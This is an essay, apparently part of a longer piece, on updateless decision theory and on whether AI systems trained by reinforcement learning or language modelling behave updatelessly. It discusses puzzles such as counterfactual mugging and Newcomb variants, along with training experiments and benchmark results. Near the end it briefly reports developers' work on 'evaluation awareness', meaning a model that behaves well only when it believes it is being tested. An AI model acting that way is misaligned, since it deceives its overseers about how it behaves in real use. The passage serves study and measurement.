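One attempt at such an agent went wrong. It used a special kind of inductor that was meant to remain uncertain about mathematics. *Universal Inductors* defines this inductor as a series of computable probability distributions over infinite strings of zeros and ones. Each distribution also assigns probabilities to statements about the string, and together these probabilities must form a logical inductor that receives no theorems to learn from.

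One part of the agent deduces mathematical facts, and the other chooses a policy that assigns an answer, 0 or 1, to each set of facts the first part might deduce. The second part scores each policy by averaging the utility of all the possible strings in which it chooses that policy, weighted by the inductor's probabilities. It adopts the policy with the highest average and only then applies it to the facts the first part has deduced. UDT 1.1 chooses in the same way, but with observations in place of deduced facts.

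The attempt fails because the inductor can predict the digits of pi without any theorems. If each place in the string records whether a digit of pi is odd, a short program can print the whole string. A string that matches this one up to some distant place and then differs needs a longer program. The inductor gives more probability to strings with short programs, so a powerful inductor gives a high probability to the pattern continuing.

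In the universal prior, each extra bit of program halves a string's probability. Picking out the millionth place of pi takes about twenty bits, so if an inductor weighted strings this way, a string that differed from pi only at that place would be roughly a million times less likely than the true one. The agent needs to give the winning result a probability of about 1% to pay Omega, so an agent with this inductor would refuse even before it had deduced anything.

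The inductor is uncertain about which mathematical theory describes its world, but for the mugging it needs to be uncertain about what a particular calculation will return. Withholding theorems doesn't produce this uncertainty if the inductor has time to find the pattern itself.

### A stronger reasoner that ends up poorer

In the mugging, calculating the digit saves the agent $100 once Omega has asked. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem the philosopher Gary Drescher described, calculating first can cost the agent a million dollars. This is Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, but the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor will do. Whether the opaque box turns out to be full or empty, taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without fully simulating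 the agent, so it leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while one too weak to calculate the prediction might have taken only the opaque box and won the million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two exact versions with proof-based UDT, which tries the highest payoff first. Both versions use two systems of axioms, ordinary arithmetic and a standard set theory, and the set theory can prove that arithmetic never proves anything false.

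In the first version, the predictor searches all proofs in arithmetic, while the agent searches only proofs in set theory up to some large fixed length. The agent can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box exactly when it does. Its axioms imply that anything arithmetic proves is true, and its own search is finite, so a proof in arithmetic can establish what the agent does by writing out every step. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking one box earns $1 million and no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box, which the predictor has filled.

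The second version swaps the two systems, so the predictor uses set theory, with a limit on proof length, and the agent searches all proofs in arithmetic. Because the predictor's search is finite, the agent can follow it to the end. If the predictor has filled the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, which is the first payoff it looks for, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the agent proves that taking both earns $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so it still takes both. The predictor can prove all this, so it leaves the box empty.

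The two agents differ in what they can prove about the predictor. The first agent has less time to search, but its axioms guarantee that the prediction is correct. The second can calculate the prediction, but it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are sound. A commenter noted that taking both boxes is arguably right for an agent with no such guarantee, but still found the result worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box would earn nothing and never proves that it would earn $1 million.

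A similar problem arises in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a number. If the numbers add up to no more than ten, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9 and expects it to predict this and write 1. It does, and ends up with only $1 because it is so good at predicting her. As in Chicken, the player who responds sensibly gives way to the one who has already committed.

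Calculating the prediction in Newcomb's problem is much like looking inside the box. An updateless agent can take one box even after seeing the million, and it could do the same after calculating that the million is there, if it treated the result as an observation. Nesov suggested a simpler remedy, in which the agent decides quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. But the agent must then reason well enough in this quick decision to see that one-boxing is the better policy.

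### Letting the earlier self think a little

*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, the fifth post in Diffractor's UDT1.01 series, contains the most developed proposal for such a first decision in this line of work. A later agent may need to ask what its earlier self would have believed about a question the earlier self never considered. The earlier beliefs therefore have to be a procedure that can answer new questions, rather than a fixed list. That procedure needs some time to compute, but with too much time it would work out the digit.

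Diffractor lets the thinking time grow in proportion to the length of the question. A trillion has twelve zeros, so the agent might get twelve seconds to think about the trillionth digit of pi, and fifteen for the quadrillionth. It can't calculate either digit in that time, so it gives each outcome a probability of one half and pays. It recognises the third digit at once and refuses. It also refuses if Omega asks for money because 206,892,346 is even, since reading the number is enough to see that.

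Someone could get around the limit by stating the question inefficiently. If Omega spent months saying "one plus one plus one" to specify the billionth digit, the agent would have time to calculate it and could keep its money. Diffractor accepts this result, and it seems harmless when the agent only has to decide whether to pay. But the agent's choice can then depend on how someone phrases the offer, which another party might exploit.

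An ordinary logical inductor can't supply these beliefs. Its traders may base a bet on the price of any other statement, so the inductor has to calculate all its prices together. By any given day, it has also priced far fewer statements than a later agent might ask about. Diffractor fixes this by grouping statements by length, with no upper limit. A trader betting on one group can use only the prices of statements of that length or shorter, from the same day or earlier. It then takes its remaining money to the group of next-longer statements. To find the price of one statement, the inductor now has to solve only a finite number of smaller problems, and no trader can bet more than it has.

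This lets an early inductor assign probabilities to statements it hasn't yet considered. Diffractor tried to combine it with the rest of UDT1.01 but got lost in the technical details, and has invited others to continue.

A reader of the post thought that what matters is whether Omega knew the digit when it made the offer, not how much the agent has calculated. An Omega that knows which digits are even can choose an even one and collect from every agent that pays. In Diffractor's version, Omega asks for $10 and the prize is $100. If h is the probability that Omega chose the digit without knowing it, paying is worth 45h − 10(1 − h), so the agent should pay only if h is above about 18%. The reader is right that the agent must consider this first. But even an agent convinced that Omega is honest needs a probability for the digit, and that depends on how long the agent has been calculating.

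### How much calculation should come first?

The designer of an updateless AI must decide how much the AI may calculate before it fixes its policy. An AI that calculates too little may misunderstand an offer or, like the drivers who crashed, commit itself on a poor guess about how others will respond. But if it calculates too much, it will reject bargains that the designer would have wanted it to accept, and a predictor may leave the box empty.

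For digits of pi, a sensible rule is for the AI to set aside only what its designer couldn't calculate. A designer who knows the third digit gains nothing from an AI that pays when that digit is even, but one who can't work out the trillionth digit expects to gain $45 from an AI that pays Diffractor's honest Omega. Similarly, a designer who had already seen heads had no reason to make the AI pay on heads.

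It is harder to decide whether an AI should set aside the calculations it is likely to need in practice, such as what a rival's program will do. An AI that doesn't know a digit can start from even odds, but it has no particular odds to start from when it doesn't know a rival's program, and a hasty estimate could be badly wrong. A designer would want the AI to study the rival carefully. But if the rival is also studying the AI, as in the number game, the AI may do worse by responding to everything it finds out.

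Most calculations don't raise this problem. The cold-store program can multiply 0.09 by $600 and use the answer, because nobody pays it according to what it would have done if the answer had been different. As with observations, the AI can use its latest results unless the payoff depends on how it would have acted on a different result. It has to calculate to recognise those exceptions, so the designer must allow at least that much calculation before the policy is fixed.

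The best policy for Omega's question about pi is to refuse if the prior already includes the digit and to pay if the prior gives even odds. The updateless standard therefore doesn't settle the case until the designer specifies which calculations the prior includes.

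## Do existing AI systems behave like updateless agents?

Engineers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, using a learning rule to adjust its parameters until its outputs score well. They don't write in a prior or a list of policies, so to find out whether the system is updateless, we have to ask what behaviour its training favours, how the trained network computes its outputs, and how it responds when someone describes a decision problem to it. The answers may differ, since a network could pay Omega because training reinforced paying, yet still generate arguments that paying is irrational.

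### What training rewards

Suppose engineers run many versions of a network through thousands of nights in the cold store and keep the version with the lowest average cost. They end up with a network that follows the alarm. This selection resembles ex ante choice, with the frequency of faults in training serving as the prior and a low average cost corresponding to high expected utility. But the average cost doesn't show whether the network tracks the probability of a fault or has only learned to call the engineer when it hears the alarm.

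The same procedure would select a network that pays Omega on "heads", because over many tosses it averages $4,950 more per toss than one that refuses.

Most learning rules, though, adjust one network rather than compare whole networks. They make each of its past acts more or less likely, according to the reward they credit to that act. Suppose an episode is one coin toss and whatever follows from it. The network pays only in episodes where the coin landed heads, and paying there always loses $100. The $10,000 arrives in other episodes, where the network never faced the choice. A rule that credits acts only with rewards from their own episode therefore trains the network to refuse, unless the rule also counts Omega's simulation as something the network did.

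### Earlier rewards and later ones

Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that the usual methods of reinforcement learning, which train a system by rewarding it, favour updating. These methods credit an act only with the reward that comes at that moment or later in the episode. He argues that crediting each act with the whole episode's reward would favour a form of updateless behaviour, because it treats the whole policy as the thing to improve.

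Suppose a shop program deals with a customer who predicts whether it will deliver his order. If he expects it to deliver, he pays $10 in advance; otherwise there is no deal. Once he has paid, delivering costs the program $1 and not delivering costs it nothing. Suppose also that training includes 100 episodes in which the program would deliver if paid and 100 in which it wouldn't, and that the customer predicts correctly in 90% of each group. He then pays in 90 of the first 100 episodes and 10 of the second 100.

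| How the rule scores an answer to the payment | Deliver | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward, averaged over the payments | −$1 | $0 |
| Whole episode's reward, averaged over the payments | $9 | $10 |
| Whole episode's reward, added up | $810 | $100 |

Delivering is the better policy because it earns $8.10 per episode, while keeping the money earns $1. But crediting the whole episode isn't enough to teach an agent to deliver. If the learning rule averages rewards over the episodes in which the customer paid, it in effect conditions on the payment and favors keeping the money. It favors delivering only if it adds up the rewards, because the total also depends on how often each answer leads to a payment.

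The simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of acts directly, add rewards up in this way. But many versions first subtract the average reward for the situation, so an act is reinforced only if its reward exceeds that average. Here the average after a payment is $9.10. Delivering earns 10 cents less than that and keeping the money earns 90 cents more, so the program learns to keep the money.

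Casper's rule also works only if the customer can predict what the program will do in each episode. Suppose the customer knows only that it delivers half the time, and so pays in half of the episodes where it delivers and half of those where it keeps the money. The totals are then $450 for delivering and $500 for keeping the money. Casper is right that ignoring earlier rewards favours updating, but counting them doesn't necessarily make a learner updateless.

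### Learners that value each act

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the environment responds to the probabilities with which a learner chooses its actions. For example, if a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, careful driving may look clearly better. But once other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front of those cars, and careful driving loses some of its advantage.

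The learners in the study are value-based, meaning that they keep an estimate of the expected reward for each act in each situation. They mostly take the act with the highest estimate but sometimes try others. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box earns 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 if not, while taking both earns 15 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 5 if not. The probability that the predictor expects one-boxing equals the learner's current probability of choosing it.

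When a learner takes one box 90% of the time, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing averages 14. The learner therefore takes both boxes more often, which lowers both averages, but two-boxing still averages 5 more. It ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 5, though it would have earned 10 by always taking one.

Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If such a learner settles on a policy while continuing to explore, and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes. The learner observes nothing before it chooses here, so its mistake comes from valuing acts one at a time rather than from updating. If the predictor instead foresees each particular act with some fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one, and the learner's estimates correctly reflect the benefit of taking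 one box.

When several policies are ratifiable, as in the matching problem with rewards of 10 or 20, a learner may converge on a poor one. A learner that stops exploring can converge on a wider range of policies, even one-boxing, because it no longer observes the reward for two-boxing.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death waits in whichever of two cities he expects you to visit, and the best policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that always has a favourite act, apart from occasional exploration, can't adopt that policy, so it keeps changing its favourite. Learners do better if their probabilities of choosing each act vary smoothly with their estimates of the acts' values. In an asymmetric version of the problem, these learners reliably found the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem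 with three acts in which learners of this kind almost surely never converge.

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, which these theorems don't cover, for later work. They also mention learners that estimate the value of whole policies, which would avoid the difficulty in principle, but they thought it unclear how practical that would be. Other researchers design learners specifically for such problems, as in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

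Researchers can test a learner directly for updateless behaviour. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that keep a copy of the learner, train it alongside the original, and use it to work out what the original would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. One such environment uses the copy to determine how the learner would act if its history were the same except that every reward had been zero. An engineer could build counterfactual mugging the same way, using the copy as Omega's simulation.

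### Acting by predicting success

A system can also act without learning a value for each act. Engineers can train a network to predict what people do next, then ask it for acts that are likely given a good outcome. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) shows that this method doesn't generally give the best policy.

In their example, a runner in a mountain race first chooses between a ridge and a forest. On the ridge, one path at the next fork leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. In the forest, each path at the next fork succeeds with probability ¾. If the network has learned from runners who choose at random, the chance of success is ½ after choosing the ridge and ¾ after choosing the forest. Conditioning on success therefore gives the ridge a probability of ½ / (½ + ¾), or 40%, and the forest 60%.

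But the network will condition on success again at the second fork, so it will always avoid the chasm there. Taking the ridge therefore always succeeds, and the network should take it every time. Its actual policy succeeds only 85% of the time, because at the first fork it predicts that it will later choose randomly, like the runners it learned from.

Retraining the network on its own actions reduces the error. If each round starts from the previous policy and conditions on success again, the probability of taking the ridge rises from 40% to 47%, then to 54%, and approaches 100% with further rounds. Karwowski and Douglas prove that such retraining reduces the mismatch and raises the average reward. It teaches the network to anticipate its own later choices, which an ordinary updating agent that plans ahead already does. It doesn't teach the network to give weight to payments in branches that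 its observations have ruled out.

### The judge's decision theory

Language models often learn from scores that a person or another program assigns to their answers. Oesterheld (2019) studies this arrangement in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. When an agent tries to maximise an overseer's score, its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to evaluate its acts both guide it. Which of the two describes its behaviour depends on the situation.

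Whether the overseer updates on the coin's result could matter in the same way. A judge who knows that the coin landed heads, and scores each answer by how much money it leaves the model with, will score refusing Omega higher, while a judge who scores the answer as part of a plan made before the toss will score paying higher. A model trained on either judge's scores could learn the corresponding habit without computing anything about what would have happened if the coin had landed tails.

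### Training a model against its copies

A 2026 experiment shows that a learning rule can also change a model's stated views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a LessWrong post, describes training Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets -1.

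For each of 32 prompts, the researchers sampled 16 answers at a time. They graded each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. If eight answers cooperate, each of them is paired with seven cooperators and eight defectors and scores −0.07. Each defecting answer is paired with eight cooperators and seven defectors and scores 1.07. The average is 0.5, so the rule reinforces defection, even though a group that always cooperated would score 1 and a group that always defected would score 0.

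Each answer gets credit for its whole episode, which lasts only one move. That doesn't help, because the rule holds the other 15 answers fixed when it compares one answer with the rest. Bell's learners took both boxes for the same reason.

In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory after 70 steps of training. The researchers also asked it 130 questions about its attitudes to decision theory. On 24 of them, its answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and on 2 it changed the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect cheaply, and they think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model directly on such games. They expect more general training with several agents to create a weaker and noisier pressure towards CDT, but don't know how large it would be.

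### What language models say

The 130 questions come from DTBench, a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the dataset now has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model can reason correctly about Newcomb-like problems, and guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 have no agreed answer and ask what the model would recommend.

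*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which studies cooperation between similar models, gives examples of questions in this style. In one, Alice is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. An updating agent has a reason to want one, since it does better if it doesn't see what is in the boxes. A model can work this out about Alice without being an updating agent itself.

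Recent models are very good at such reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. The Kimi researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, and each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. When Kimi itself leaned toward a theory other than CDT, it was mostly toward FDT or UDT, and rarely toward EDT as such.

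FDT recommends ignoring some observations, but answers to the attitude questions give little evidence on whether models would do so. Most of the questions separate CDT from EDT, and on most of those an updateless agent agrees with EDT. In comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, members of the team behind the dataset say that only a few questions, such as counterfactual mugging, separate updating from updateless theories.

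After excluding questions that also tested something else, one team member found 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT, its updateless version and FDT all give the same answer, so Opus 4.7 was departing from all three. Only 2 depended on whether the agent updates. Opus 4.7 departed from the updating answer on those at least some of the time, as an updateless agent would, but two questions are far too few to support a conclusion. The team tentatively planned to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

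In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll on LessWrong, the major models took one box in Newcomb's problem, smoked in the smoking lesion problem and gave heads a probability of one third in Sleeping Beauty. Its author says the poll wasn't rigorous. Even a reliable version wouldn't show how a model would bet. A model that gave heads a probability of one third and also used the evidential reasoning often given for one-boxing would overpay for Beauty's ticket. Asking a model what it would pay for the ticket would test its policy better than asking for a probability.

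A model's stated view is not evidence of how it chooses, and it may not be stable. After its training, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this problem, it answered yes in none of 20, because its reasoning led it to agree with the site's usual view that cooperating is rational. Choices that affect the model's score, in problems where updating changes the answer, would be stronger evidence.

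### Tests and real use

A language model that reasons about whether its prompt comes from a real user or an examiner is forming a self-locating belief. Developers look for this kind of reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (2026), for example, lists "evaluation awareness" among the things the company investigated. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, that belief is affecting its choices. As in the example with 999 simulated calls, an updateless agent with a goal about the whole world could choose one answer for both real and test prompts without first deciding which kind it had received.

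### What developers aim for

No developer is publicly known to design its models to follow UDT. Such a plan would most likely appear in model cards, the laboratories' research posts or technical discussions on LessWrong, and the work on decision theory in these sources mostly concerns measurement. Anthropic included a decision-theory evaluation in its documentation for Opus 4.7, and worked with the research organisation Redwood Research on the index that now includes DTBench. Developers don't publish everything about how they train their models, so one could have such an aim without announcing it.

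The test results don't require that explanation. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Anthropic's models sided with EDT more often as they got better at the reasoning questions, and that the trend was almost linear. It could come from training on text by people who favour such theories, from better reasoning, or from a deliberate choice by the developer. When someone asked Opus 4.7 directly whether it endorsed EDT, it said no.
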